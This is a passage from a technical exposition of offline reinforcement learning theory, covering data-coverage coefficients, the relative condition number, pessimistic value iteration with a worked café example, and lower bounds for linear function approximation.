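The intermediate policies in value iteration cannot be known in advance, so early analyses required the data to cover all policies. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) credits the original definition of concentrability coefficients to Rémi Munos in 2003. Munos used such coefficients again in 2007, and in 2008 with Csaba Szepesvári. These versions could be intricate. Scherrer, for instance, defines a separate coefficient for each number of steps $i$ and averages them, with smaller weights for later steps. Each coefficient is the largest factor by which any sequence of $i$ policies can raise the probability of a state above its share of the data.

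Chen and Jiang simplify the definition. They call a distribution over state-action pairs *admissible* if some policy, which may change from step to step, produces it at some step. The all-policy coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio of any admissible distribution to $\nu$. In the café example, always serving leaves the machine clogged in 75% of third hours. A policy that then rinses the machine visits a state-action pair that makes up 1% of the log, which gives the largest ratio, 75. This policy determines the coefficient even though rinsing in the last hour is pointless.

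*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020), by Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues, objects to assuming a bounded all-policy concentrability coefficient, because the coefficient can be large or infinite even when finding a good policy should be easy. For example, if there are two actions and 99% of the logged actions are the better one, the coefficient is 100. If the worse action is never logged, the coefficient is infinite.

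Chen and Jiang use the coefficient to bound the number of records needed by fitted Q-iteration, which repeats the regression of value iteration on the same log. If the class of candidate value functions is rich enough, this number grows in proportion to $C$ and to the logarithm of the number of candidates. They also prove that some restriction of this kind is necessary. Without any limit on the dynamics of the environment, no algorithm can succeed with a number of records polynomial in the relevant quantities, even with the most favorable data distribution.

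Suppose an environment has 20 successive binary choices, each leading to a new state, so that there are about a million final states. In any logged dataset, at least one final state receives at most a millionth of the data. Some policy reaches that state every time, so $C$ is at least a million. Whether $C$ is small therefore depends partly on the environment, since it can be small only if different policies cannot lead to very different states.

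### Coverage of one policy

In the same branching environment, any single deterministic policy passes through only 20 of the choices, and a log of that policy's own episodes covers it perfectly. The single-policy coefficient $C^\star$ is the ratio $C^\pi$ for an optimal policy alone. Scherrer compared it with the all-policy coefficients in 2014 and proved that it is the weakest requirement among those he studied: whenever one of the others is finite, so is $C^\star$, but the converse fails. At the time, guarantees in terms of $C^\star$ applied to algorithms that could collect further data. In 2021, Rashidinejad and colleagues extended them to a fixed log and built their framework for offline learning around the coefficient. They note that any other comparator policy could replace the optimal one.

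$C^\star$ is at least 1 because $d^{\pi^\star}$ and $\nu$ both sum to 1, so $d^{\pi^\star}$ cannot be smaller than $\nu$ everywhere. It equals 1 only if the two distributions are the same, as with expert data. If every pair makes up at least a share $\nu_{\min}$ of the log, $C^\star$ is at most $1/\nu_{\min}$. The café's best policy has $C^\star = 0.167/0.01 \approx 17$. Always serving, the weaker comparator, has a coefficient of about 1.2, which means the log covers it better.

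The maximum ratio can overstate the difficulty when an optimal policy spends most of its time in a few states. Suppose there are 100 states with two actions each, the log covers all 200 pairs equally, and the optimal policy spends 90% of its time at one pair. Then $C^\star = 0.9 \times 200 = 180$. Chen and colleagues describe a clipped version that caps $d^{\pi^\star}(s,a)$ at $1/S$, where $S$ is the number of states. The clipped coefficient in this example is $0.01 \times 200 = 2$. The number of episodes sufficient for a given tolerance scales with $S$ times the coefficient, so clipping reduces this factor from 18,000 to 200. The smaller figure is more sensible, since the pair the optimal policy visits most appears once in every 200 records. Many of the upper and lower bounds still hold with the clipped coefficient, which can be as low as $1/S$.

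### Using the structure of the value functions

All of these ratios treat each state-action pair as unrelated to the others. But an error at one pair often implies an error elsewhere, and the log may reveal it there. Zanette (2023), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, uses a coefficient that takes this into account:

$$C_{\mathcal F}^\pi = \sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[(f - \mathcal T f)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[(f - \mathcal T f)^2\big]}.$$

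Here $\mathcal F$ is the class of candidate value functions, and $\mathcal T f$ is the expected reward plus the value $f$ assigns to the next state, so $f - \mathcal T f$ is a Bellman error. The coefficient compares only errors the learner could make. It never exceeds the density ratio $C^\pi$, because the change of measure applies to each $f$ separately.

In the three-feature model of the café, the two rinsing pairs share a feature, so a Bellman error for a clogged machine also appears for a clean one. Rinsing accounts for 6% of the actions in the log and 17% under the best policy, so the coefficient is 17/6 ≈ 2.8, while the density ratio is 17.

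### The relative condition number

In a linear MDP, every Bellman error of a linear function is itself linear in the features. One can then drop the value functions from the definition and compare directions in feature space directly. Write $\Sigma_\nu = \mathbb{E}_\nu[\phi\phi^\top]$ for the second-moment matrix of the data's features and $\Sigma_{\tilde\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{d^{\tilde\pi}}[\phi\phi^\top]$ for that of the comparator's. Zhang and colleagues define the relative condition number as

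$$\kappa = \sup_{w} \frac{w^\top \Sigma_{\tilde\pi}\, w}{w^\top \Sigma_\nu\, w}, \qquad \text{with } \tfrac00 = 0.$$

If the learner's weights are off by $w$, the numerator is the mean squared error on the comparator's distribution, and the denominator is the same error on the logged data. In the tabular case, $\kappa$ equals the comparator's density ratio.

The idea comes from the theory of policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to raise its return. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), by Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, treats approximation in these methods as supervised learning under distribution shift. It uses a condition number to measure how well the learner has explored, and its guarantees avoid an explicit worst-case dependence on the number of states.

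A two-dimensional example shows how $\kappa$ differs from a density ratio. The log contains the feature vector $e_1 = (1,0)$ with probability 0.9 and $e_2 = (0,1)$ with probability 0.1. The comparator always takes an action with the feature vector $v = (e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$, which never occurs in the log. Its density ratio is infinite. The matrices, however, are

$$\Sigma_\nu = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{\tilde\pi} = vv^\top = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

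and the quantity to maximize is $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2)^2 / (0.9\,w_1^2 + 0.1\,w_2^2)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the maximum is

$$\kappa = v^\top \Sigma_\nu^{-1} v = \frac12\left(\frac{1}{0.9} + \frac{1}{0.1}\right) \approx 5.6,$$

which the ratio attains at $w = (1/0.9,\; 1/0.1)$. A comparator that always uses $e_2$ has $\kappa = 10$. So the log covers the action it never shows better than the one it shows 10% of the time.

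Suppose rewards are linear in the features, with noise of standard deviation 1, and the learner fits 1,000 records by least squares. The standard error of the predicted reward is about $\sqrt{10/1000} = 0.10$ for $e_2$ and $\sqrt{5.6/1000} = 0.075$ for $v$. The error is smaller for $v$ because its prediction relies partly on the weight of $e_1$, which the learner estimates accurately.

In a linear model, an infinite concentrability coefficient does not always make consistent policy improvement from the data alone impossible, although Steier writes that it does. Steier's claim fits the café with no record of rinsing a clogged machine, where nothing connects the missing pair to the others. In the linear model, linearity connects them, and $\kappa$ becomes infinite only if the comparator uses a direction that the data do not span, for example if the log contains only $e_1$.

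### Which condition implies which

For any comparator $\tilde\pi$, with $C$ the all-policy coefficient,

$$\kappa \;\le\; C^{\tilde\pi} \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1}{\nu_{\min}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa \;\le\; \frac1\xi .$$

The first inequality follows from the change of measure with $g = (w^\top\phi)^2$. The second holds because an occupancy measure is an average of admissible distributions. The third holds because no probability exceeds 1. The last holds because feature vectors have length at most 1, so the numerator of $\kappa$ is at most $\|w\|^2$, while uniform coverage makes the denominator at least $\xi\|w\|^2$. In a linear MDP with linear value functions, Zanette's coefficient is also at most $\kappa$.

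None of these implications can be reversed. The two-dimensional example has $\kappa \approx 5.6$ and an infinite density ratio. The log that never contains the worse of two actions has $C^\star = 1$ and an infinite all-policy coefficient. If each action has its own feature, this log also has $\xi = 0$, but $\kappa = 1$ for the comparator that takes the better action.

Uniform coverage and all-policy concentrability do not imply each other. The two-dimensional example has $\xi = 0.1$, but a policy that takes the unseen action makes $C$ infinite. Conversely, suppose the café's model had a third machine state, "frozen", that never occurs. The log would have no records of it, so $\xi = 0$ in the tabular model, but $C$ would remain 75 because no policy visits that state.

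For the café's best policy, the measures have very different sizes:

| Measure | Four features | Three features |
|---|---|---|
| $1/\xi$ | 100 | 17 |
| All-policy coefficient $C$ | 75 | 75 |
| Single-policy coefficient $C^\star$ | 17 | 17 |
| Relative condition number $\kappa$ | 17 | 2.8 |

The density ratios do not change with the model because they ignore the features.

### Why ξ is at most 1/d

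The eigenvalues of $\Sigma_\nu$ sum to its trace, $\mathbb{E}_\nu\|\phi\|^2 \le 1$. There are $d$ of them, so the smallest is at most $1/d$. In the café with four features, this means the rarest of the four pairs makes up at most a quarter of the log.

With 1,000 features, $1/\xi$ is at least 1,000 even for an ideally designed log. The corruption term in the uniform-coverage bound is proportional to $\varepsilon/\xi$, so it grows at least in proportion to $d\varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues note that this matches their lower bound up to factors of $H$, so a tighter proof could not remove the dependence on dimension.

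$\xi$ also depends on the units of the features. Halving every feature vector reduces $\xi$ to a quarter of its value, although the log contains the same information. $\kappa$ does not change under this or any other invertible linear transformation, because both matrices transform together. In any dimension, $\kappa$ equals 1 when the log has the same distribution as the comparator.

### How κ enters a bound

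Suppose a regression has produced weights that are off by $\Delta w$, with root-mean-square error $\rho = \sqrt{\Delta w^\top \Sigma_\nu \Delta w}$ over the log. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the error at a single state-action pair satisfies

$$|\phi^\top \Delta w| \le \rho\, \|\phi\|_{\Sigma_\nu^{-1}}, \qquad \|\phi\|_{\Sigma_\nu^{-1}} = \sqrt{\phi^\top \Sigma_\nu^{-1} \phi}.$$

The norm on the right is large in directions with little data. In the two-dimensional example it is 1.05 for $e_1$, 2.36 for $v$ and 3.16 for $e_2$. A pessimistic learner subtracts a multiple of this norm from its estimates, and its gap is then at most twice the sum of these penalties along the comparator's episodes. What matters is therefore the average norm over the comparator's visits:

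$$\mathbb{E}_{d^{\tilde\pi}}\|\phi\|_{\Sigma_\nu^{-1}} \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{d^{\tilde\pi}}\big[\phi^\top\Sigma_\nu^{-1}\phi\big]} = \sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_\nu^{-1}\Sigma_{\tilde\pi}\big)} \le \sqrt{\kappa\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_\nu^{-1}\Sigma_\nu\big)} = \sqrt{d\kappa}.$$

The first step holds because the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. The second rewrites the quadratic form as a trace. The third uses the definition of $\kappa$, by which $\Sigma_{\tilde\pi}$ is at most $\kappa\Sigma_\nu$ in every direction. The remaining trace is that of the $d$-dimensional identity matrix.

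Zhang and colleagues obtain $\sqrt{5d\kappa}$ because $\Sigma_\nu$ is unknown in practice. The learner instead uses the matrix of the recorded features, plus a small multiple of the identity to make it invertible. The factor of 5 accounts for the difference between this matrix and $\Sigma_\nu$.

With clean data, their final bound on the gap is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

$$\big(H^2 d + H^{5/2}\sqrt d\,\big)\sqrt{\frac{d\kappa}{N}}.$$

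Doubling $\kappa$ has the same effect on the bound as discarding half of the logged data. The clean-data bound under uniform coverage is of order $H^3 d/(\xi\sqrt N)$. If $\xi = 0.01$, the factor $1/\xi$ is 100, whereas $\sqrt\kappa$ is at most 10 for any comparator.

The factor $\sqrt d$ appears because each pair is penalized separately. If $\Delta w$ were known, the comparator's average error would be at most $\sqrt{\Delta w^\top \Sigma_{\tilde\pi}\Delta w} \le \sqrt\kappa\,\rho$, with no $d$. But the direction of the error in the weights is unknown, so the penalty must cover the worst direction at every pair, and these directions differ. The loss can also be smaller than the formula gives. The comparator that always uses $v$ has an average norm of $\sqrt{5.6} \approx 2.4$, while $\sqrt{d\kappa}$ is 3.3.

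### What κ ignores

$\kappa$ accounts for the comparator's visits but not those of other policies. So even when a log has $\kappa = 1$, a learner that does not guard against estimation error can choose a rarely recorded action because it overestimates that action's value.

$\kappa$ also does not measure whether the linear model is correct. In the three-feature café, $\kappa$ is 2.8 whether rinsing works equally well on both machines or usually fails on a clogged one, because the features and the log are the same in both cases. A wrong model is especially risky for the comparator that uses $v$, since no record could contradict the prediction for $v$.

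Good coverage is also not enough if the class of value functions does not contain the Bellman updates of its own members. A class that does is called *Bellman complete*, and linear functions are Bellman complete in a linear MDP. Zanette bounds the error in estimating a given policy's return without assuming completeness, as long as the class contains the policy's true value function. The bound contains the coverage coefficient and a separate factor $1/(1-m)$, where $m$ is the largest fraction of a Bellman error that the class fails to capture. If $m$ is 0.7, the bound is about three times as large as in the complete case. Even with perfect coverage, the bound grows without limit as $m$ approaches 1.

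In other respects $\kappa$ is too strict. For example, in a one-step problem whose log contains only $e_1$, $\kappa$ is infinite for a comparator that takes $e_2$ once in 1,000 episodes and $e_1$ otherwise. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy that always takes $e_1$ earns at most 0.001 less on average than the comparator, so one can bound the learner's suboptimality against that policy and add 0.001.

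$\kappa$ also does not account for cancellation between errors. Estimating a policy's return in a linear MDP only requires accurate prediction at the policy's average feature vector $\bar\phi$. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) identifies $\bar\phi^\top \Sigma_\nu^{-1} \bar\phi$ as the tightest known coverage measure for this task under Bellman completeness. This measure never exceeds $\kappa$. For a comparator that uses $e_1$ and $e_2$ equally often, it is 2.8, while $\kappa$ is 5. In the tabular case it becomes $\sum d^\pi(s,a)^2/\nu(s,a)$, which averages the density ratio over the policy's visits instead of taking the maximum. For the café's best policy, the average is 3.7 and the maximum is 17.

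### Guarantees that survive an infinite ratio

Amortila and colleagues then drop Bellman completeness and assume only that the evaluated policy's own value function is linear. They replace the real environment with the best linear prediction of the next feature vector from the current one and let the features evolve under this prediction. Their measure, *feature-dynamics coverage*, is how well the data cover the resulting average. Under completeness, the prediction is exact and the measure reduces to the one based on $\bar\phi$. Otherwise, the predicted features can diverge even though the real ones remain bounded.

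The resulting error bound falls as $1/\sqrt N$ and can be finite even when density ratios are not, since the data need only span the relevant average. But the bound is for estimating the return of one given policy, and it does not limit the suboptimality gap of a policy chosen from the same log.

*Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (Lin, Miao and Zhang, 2026) bounds the suboptimality gap of a learned policy whose actions are entire curves or maps, such as a robot's trajectory or the pattern of radiation intensity in a cancer treatment. Such actions have no probability density in the usual sense, and a smooth policy may choose actions unlike any in the logged data.

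Let $e$ be the root-mean-square error over the log and $u$ the corresponding error at the actions that smooth policies choose. Ordinary coverage coefficients give a bound of the form $u \le \sqrt{C}\,e$. Lin and colleagues instead use $u \le K e^{\vartheta}$ with $0 < \vartheta \le 1$, which can hold even when no finite $C$ exists.

The main example expands each action into components that vary increasingly rapidly. Component $j$ has size about $j^{-9/4}$ in the logged actions, and its bound in the actions of smooth policies is of order $j^{-2}$. An error that involves only component $j$ therefore has size $e \approx j^{-9/4}$ on the logged actions and $u \approx j^{-2}$ on the policy's actions, up to constants. The ratio $u/e$ grows without limit, as $j^{1/4}$, but both errors shrink, with $u \approx e^{8/9}$. At $j = 10{,}000$, the error is ten times as large for the policy as for the log,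 but is only about $10^{-8}$.

Lin and colleagues also define a coefficient for a chosen accuracy $\tau$ as the largest $u^2/e^2$ among errors with $u > \tau$, which excludes directions in which the error is already negligible. In the example, errors in a single component exceed $\tau$ only for $j$ up to about $\tau^{-1/2}$, so their ratio stays finite. Restricting the errors in this way addresses the same kind of excessive strictness as in the example of the comparator that takes $e_2$ once in 1,000 episodes.

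For a two-state version of the example, the gap to the best policy falls as $n^{-2/9}$ in the number of records $n$, up to logarithmic factors, even though every action the smooth policies choose is a fixed distance from any action that could appear in the log. At this slow rate, halving the bound takes about 23 times as many records, compared with four times at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

In a simulated pendulum controlled by torque curves, the learned actions were farther from the logged actions than fresh actions from the logging policy were. Yet with a neural network as the value function, the squared difference between its last two estimates was about as large at the learned actions as over the log, at every sample size from 2,000 to 32,000. With kernel ridge regression, the ratio of the squared difference at the learned actions to that over the log rose with sample size. Distance from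 the log was a poor guide to how errors carried over to the learned actions, and the same log can cover one class of value functions better than another. The comparison uses a single error from each run, so it illustrates the theory but does not test its assumptions.

The theorem still requires coverage of states. For every policy the algorithm might return, the average of the relevant errors over the states that policy visits must be at most a constant times their root-mean-square over the logged next states. The guarantee can therefore hold even when the error ratio for actions is infinite, but it may not apply to a policy that leads to states unlike those in the log.

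## Pessimistic learning under partial coverage, and where it fails

Many logs cover some good policy far better than they cover all policies. Under such *partial coverage*, a learner may overestimate the value of state-action pairs that the log rarely contains. Pessimistic algorithms lower their value estimates for those pairs, and in linear MDPs their guarantees depend only on how well the log covers the comparator, the policy that the learned policy is compared with. With more general classes of value functions, partial coverage may not be enough.

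### Why the highest estimate misleads

A multi-armed bandit is a problem with one state, one step and several actions. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The log has 980 records of the first action and one of the second. With probability 1/4, that single record has a reward of 1, and a learner that picks the action with the highest average reward then chooses the worse action and loses 0.25 in expected reward. If there are twenty actions like the second, each recorded once, at least one has a recorded reward of 1 with probability 99.7%, so the learner loses 0.25 almost every time, even with a million more records of the good action.

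Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any log of at least 500 records, there is a bandit in which the best action makes up more than 90% of the data and this rule still has an expected gap of nearly 0.3.

Each average is an unbiased estimate, but the learner tends to pick an action whose average happens to be too high. Jin and colleagues call this effect *spurious correlation*, because the policy and the errors come from the same data. If the policy were independent of the errors, the errors would average out to zero.

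The remedy is to subtract a penalty $p(a)$ that shrinks as the number of records $N(a)$ grows, and to pick the action with the highest result. For $A$ actions with rewards between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues use

$$p(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2A/\delta)}{2N(a)}}.$$

With 21 actions and $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty is 0.06 for the good action and 1.83 for each of the others. The good action scores 0.44 and the others at most −0.83, so the learner chooses the good action.

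The general proof takes one line. Let $\hat r(a)$ be the average recorded reward and $r(a)$ the true mean, and suppose that they differ by at most $p(a)$ for every action. If $\hat a$ is the chosen action and $\tilde a$ is any other, then

$$r(\tilde a) - r(\hat a) \;\le\; r(\tilde a) - \big(\hat r(\hat a) - p(\hat a)\big) \;\le\; r(\tilde a) - \big(\hat r(\tilde a) - p(\tilde a)\big) \;\le\; 2p(\tilde a).$$

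The first step holds because the penalized score is a lower bound on the true mean, and the second because $\hat a$ has the highest score. The resulting bound does not include the chosen action's penalty, so it does not depend on how rarely the log contains that action. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, believe this inequality was already folklore.

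### Pessimistic value iteration, line by line

Jin and colleagues extend the idea to many steps. Suppose the log has $n$ episodes, each with one record per step. The algorithm sets $\hat V_{H+1} = 0$ and works backwards from $h = H$ to $h = 1$:

1. Regress the reward plus the estimated value of the next state on the features. With $\phi_i$, $r_i$ and $s_i'$ from the $i$-th record of step $h$,
$$\Lambda_h = \sum_{i=1}^n \phi_i\phi_i^\top + \lambda I, \qquad \hat w_h = \Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_i\big(r_i + \hat V_{h+1}(s_i')\big).$$
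2. Compute the bonus $\Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}$.
3. Set $\hat Q_h = \phi^\top\hat w_h - \Gamma_h$, and move any value outside the range from 0 to $H-h+1$ to the nearer end.
4. Let $\hat\pi_h$ take the action with the largest $\hat Q_h$ in each state, and let $\hat V_h$ be that largest value.

The constant $\lambda$ makes the matrix invertible, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pessimism. The name "bonus" comes from online learning, where algorithms add the same quantity to encourage exploration.

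In the tabular case, the bonus $\Gamma_h$ is $\beta$ divided by the square root of the sum of $\lambda$ and the number of matching records. The café works the same way every hour, so its learner can use all 1,000 records at each step. Suppose that $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 2$ and the recorded averages equal the true ones, and ignore the slight shrinkage that $\lambda$ causes. The bonus is then 0.08 for serving from a clean machine, 0.11 for serving from a clogged one and 0.60 for rinsing a clogged one.

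In the last hour, a clean machine is then worth 0.92 and a clogged one 0.09. In the second hour, rinsing a clogged machine scores $0.92 - 0.60 = 0.32$ and serving scores $0.2 + 0.09 - 0.11 = 0.18$, so the learner rinses, which is the best choice. With $\beta = 3$, the score for rinsing drops to zero and the score for serving to 0.08. The learner always serves and loses 0.3, although every estimate was exact before the penalty.

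### Why the learned policy's occupancy drops out

A bonus $\Gamma_h$ is *valid* if the regression's prediction is within $\Gamma_h$ of the correct target $r_h + \mathbb{E}[\hat V_{h+1}(s')]$ at every state-action pair and step. For linear MDPs, Jin and colleagues prove that the bonus is valid with probability at least $1-\delta$ when $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dHn/\delta)}$ for a constant $c$.

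Suppose the bonus is valid. The prediction's error lies between $-\Gamma_h$ and $\Gamma_h$, so subtracting $\Gamma_h$ leaves an error between $-2\Gamma_h$ and 0. Restricting the range does not change this, because the correct target always lies between 0 and $H-h+1$. Hence the Bellman error $b_h$ satisfies

$$-2\Gamma_h(s,a) \le b_h(s,a) \le 0 \quad\text{for all } s, a, h.$$

Putting this into the earlier bound on the gap gives

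$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi,\tilde\pi) \;\le\; \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[b_h]}_{\le\, 0} \;-\; \sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[b_h] \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[\Gamma_h].$$

The first sum runs over the pairs that the learned policy visits, and bounding it directly would require the data to cover every policy the algorithm might return. Pessimism makes this sum at most zero, so the proof can drop it. Jin and colleagues state the theorem for the optimal policy, but the argument holds for any comparator policy.

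The sign of the Bellman errors also makes the algorithm's estimate a lower bound on the true return of its policy, because the sum of these errors along the learned policy's episodes equals $\mathbb{E}[\hat V_1(s_1) - V_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1)]$. For the café with $\beta = 2$, the estimate is 1.79 and the learned policy returns 2.3.

Because the bound holds for all comparators at once, the learner competes with every policy that the log covers. The bound on the gap to the café's best policy is 1.02, which guarantees a return of at least $2.3 - 1.02 = 1.28$. The bound on the gap to always serving is 0.56, which guarantees at least $2.0 - 0.56 = 1.44$. Always serving has a lower return but gives the better guarantee because the log covers it much better. The learner can also do better than the staff who kept the log, because actions that the comparator never takes do not enter the bound, however often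 the staff took them.

The bonus in the theorem is much larger than the one in this example. Even if $c$ were 1, the formula would give $\beta \approx 43$ for the café's log. All the scores would then be zero, so the learner could not use them to choose an action. If each pair's share of the log stayed the same, the log would need almost half a million records before rinsing a clogged machine in the second hour got the highest score.

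### Rates with clean data

For a linear MDP, the earlier calculation with $\sqrt{d\kappa}$ bounds the comparator's average feature norm. Multiplying by $\beta$ and adding up the $H$ steps gives, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi,\tilde\pi) \lesssim d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{n}}.$$

Jin and colleagues state this rate for fixed coverage, which means treating $\kappa$ as a constant. If the comparator uses only a few directions of feature space, a factor of $\sqrt d$ disappears.

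Another factor of $\sqrt d$ comes from using the same records at every step. The regression target at step $h$ contains $\hat V_{h+1}$, which depends on the data, so the proof needs an error bound that holds for all value functions the algorithm could have produced. Jin and colleagues avoid this by splitting the episodes into $H$ groups and using one group per step. The required $\beta$ falls from order $dH$ to order $\sqrt d\,H$, but each regression has only $n/H$ records, which increases the bound by a factor of $\sqrt H$. Splitting therefore improves the bound when the horizon is shorter than the number of features.

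No algorithm can much improve the bound's dependence on the comparator's features. Jin and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is a linear MDP and a compliant dataset for which the expected ratio of the gap to $\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\|\phi\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$ is at least a constant. In their construction, the first action determines the chance of reaching a state that gives reward 1 at every later step rather than one that gives reward 0. Two actions have slightly different chances, and choosing the worse one lowers the expected return by that difference times $H-1$. The upper bound exceeds the lower one by the factor $\beta$, so "minimax optimal" here means optimal up to a factor of about $dH$.

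For problems with finitely many states, Rashidinejad and colleagues give rates in terms of $C^\star$. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. $N$ is the number of records, $S$ is the number of states, and $T$ is the effective horizon in discounted problems.

| Problem | Pessimistic rule, upper bound | Any rule, lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one step, $C^\star \ge 2$ | $\sqrt{C^\star/N}$ | $\sqrt{C^\star/N}$ |
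| Two or more states, one step | $\sqrt{S(C^\star-1)/N} + S/N$ | $\sqrt{S(C^\star-1)/N} + S/N$ |
| Many steps, $C^\star \ge 1 + 1/N$ | $\sqrt{S\,C^\star\, T^5/N}$ | $\sqrt{S(C^\star-1)T^3/N} + S\,T^2/N$ |

The term $S/N$ accounts for states where the best action never appears in the log. The factor $C^\star - 1$ is small when the data come almost entirely from an optimal policy. With 100 states, one step and 10,000 records, the middle row gives 0.11 for $C^\star = 2$ and 0.04 for $C^\star = 1.1$. The learner benefits from this without knowing $C^\star$. With many steps, the two bounds depend differently on the effective horizon and, when $C^\star$ is close to 1, on coverage. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that pessimistic value iteration achieves the better dependence on $C^\star$.

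### Is pessimism necessary?

Xiao and colleagues question whether these results single out pessimism. In a bandit with $k$ actions, they compare rules that pick the largest value of

$$\hat r(a) + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N(a)}}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, a positive one makes it optimistic, and $\alpha = 0$ picks the action with the highest average observed reward. For a fixed number of records of each action, every $\alpha$ within a suitable range around zero has a worst-case gap over reward distributions of at most order $\sqrt{\log(kN)/N_{\min}}$, where $N_{\min}$ is the number of records of the least-tried action. No rule can guarantee a gap smaller than a constant times $1/\sqrt{N_{\min}}$, so all of these rules are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

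This result is consistent with the failure of choosing the action with the highest average. With fixed counts, the worst case includes problems where the least-tried action is the best one, and no rule can reliably identify it from a few records. Rashidinejad and colleagues exclude those problems by bounding $C^\star$, which requires the log to contain the best action often enough. The argument for pessimism therefore depends on the assumption that the log covers a good action.

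The rules perform very differently on individual problems. Xiao and colleagues' bound for the pessimistic rule is small if at least one good action has many records. Their bound for the optimistic rule is small if there is a good action such that every worse action has many records. In simulations with 100 actions, the pessimistic rule did better when most records were of the best or tenth-best action. The optimistic rule did better when the best action, or the ten best, had few records and the rest had equal numbers.

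The conditions that favor optimism are less common. Suppose a randomly chosen set of $m$ out of $k$ actions has unlimited data and the rest have one record each. The pessimistic rule then has the smaller bound with probability at least $1 - m!(k-m)!/k!$, which is 50% for one of two actions and 99.6% for five of ten. Simulations of the actual gaps showed the same trend.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best minimax-optimal rule on every problem. This standard is hard to meet because a rule that leans toward action 1 does extremely well whenever action 1 is better. They propose a different criterion, which divides the gap by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value when its identity is known. The pessimistic rule is optimal under this criterion up to a logarithmic factor, while the ratio can be arbitrarily large for the other two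 rules. This is a reason to prefer pessimism for anyone who accepts the criterion, but the criterion already favors rules that do well when the log is informative about the best action.

Even with good coverage, a penalty is not always best. In a bandit with $C^\star$ below 2, the error from picking the most common action in the data shrinks exponentially with the sample size. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that no setting of the penalty is optimal both in this case and for larger $C^\star$. A very strong penalty amounts to picking the most common action, which fails when $C^\star$ exceeds 2. In one-step problems with at least two states, however, one pessimistic rule is optimal for all $C^\star$.

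A Bayesian alternative keeps a probability distribution over the environments that could have produced the log and maximizes the average return over them. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman et al., 2026) illustrates this with a bandit in which the log contains only one of two actions, which pays off half of the time. A learner with a strong enough penalty repeats that action for all 100 rounds of deployment. The Bayesian learner's policy has memory, so it tries the unseen action a few times and then settles on the better one. This loses only a little reward if the unseen action is worse, and gains a lot if it is much better.

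This approach changes the problem as well as the algorithm, because the policy continues to learn after deployment. In a hospital, the trial and error it relies on could harm patients.

Ni and colleagues also built a version for simulated robots. It trains 100 models of the environment and then trains the policy in each, stopping a simulated run when the models' predictions differ too much. It averaged 80.1 on 12 datasets of walking and running robots, compared with 83.6 for the best conservative method. It had the highest mean score on 7 of 33 datasets, and three of these gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality ones with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality ones with narrow coverage.

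Overestimation remained a problem without the penalty. When the runs stopped at a lower level of disagreement, the average score on the 12 datasets fell to 22.5, because the learner relied more on inflated estimates of what came after the cutoff. For one hopping robot, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings per dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which is common practice in these benchmarks but impossible when only logged data is available.

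### When values are linear but the environment is not

The guarantees above for pessimistic value iteration all assume a linear MDP or separate estimates for each state-action pair. A weaker assumption is *realizability*, meaning that the class of candidate value functions contains the true one. In ordinary regression, realizability and good coverage are enough for accurate prediction. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove that these two conditions are not enough for decisions over many steps.

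Even when the action values of every policy are linear in $d$ known features and the data have the best possible uniform coverage, $\xi = 1/d$, at each step, estimating the return of a given policy to within a constant error, with probability 0.9, can require on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records. With $d = 10$ features and $H = 20$ steps, this is about 95 trillion. The environments that require this many records have only two actions and a number of states proportional to $dH$.

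A linear MDP avoids this because the Bellman update of *any* value function is linear in the features. Here only the true action values need to be linear. Once the estimate for step $h+1$ is slightly wrong, the correct regression target at step $h$ may no longer be linear, and the error can grow by a constant factor with each step backwards. Wang and colleagues show that standard repeated linear regression stays unbiased in their setting, but its variance grows exponentially with the horizon. One of their constructions has random rewards and deterministic transitions, and another has the reverse, so either source of noise is enough.

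The result also applies to learning a policy. Suppose the first action either ends the episode with a reward of 0.5 or leads into one of these environments. To choose well, the learner must find out whether the environment is worth more than 0.5.

Andrea Zanette proved a related exponential lower bound in 2021 for problems without a fixed horizon. It holds even if the learner knows the exact rewards and transition probabilities at the logged pairs and the data distribution is the best one for the class of problems.

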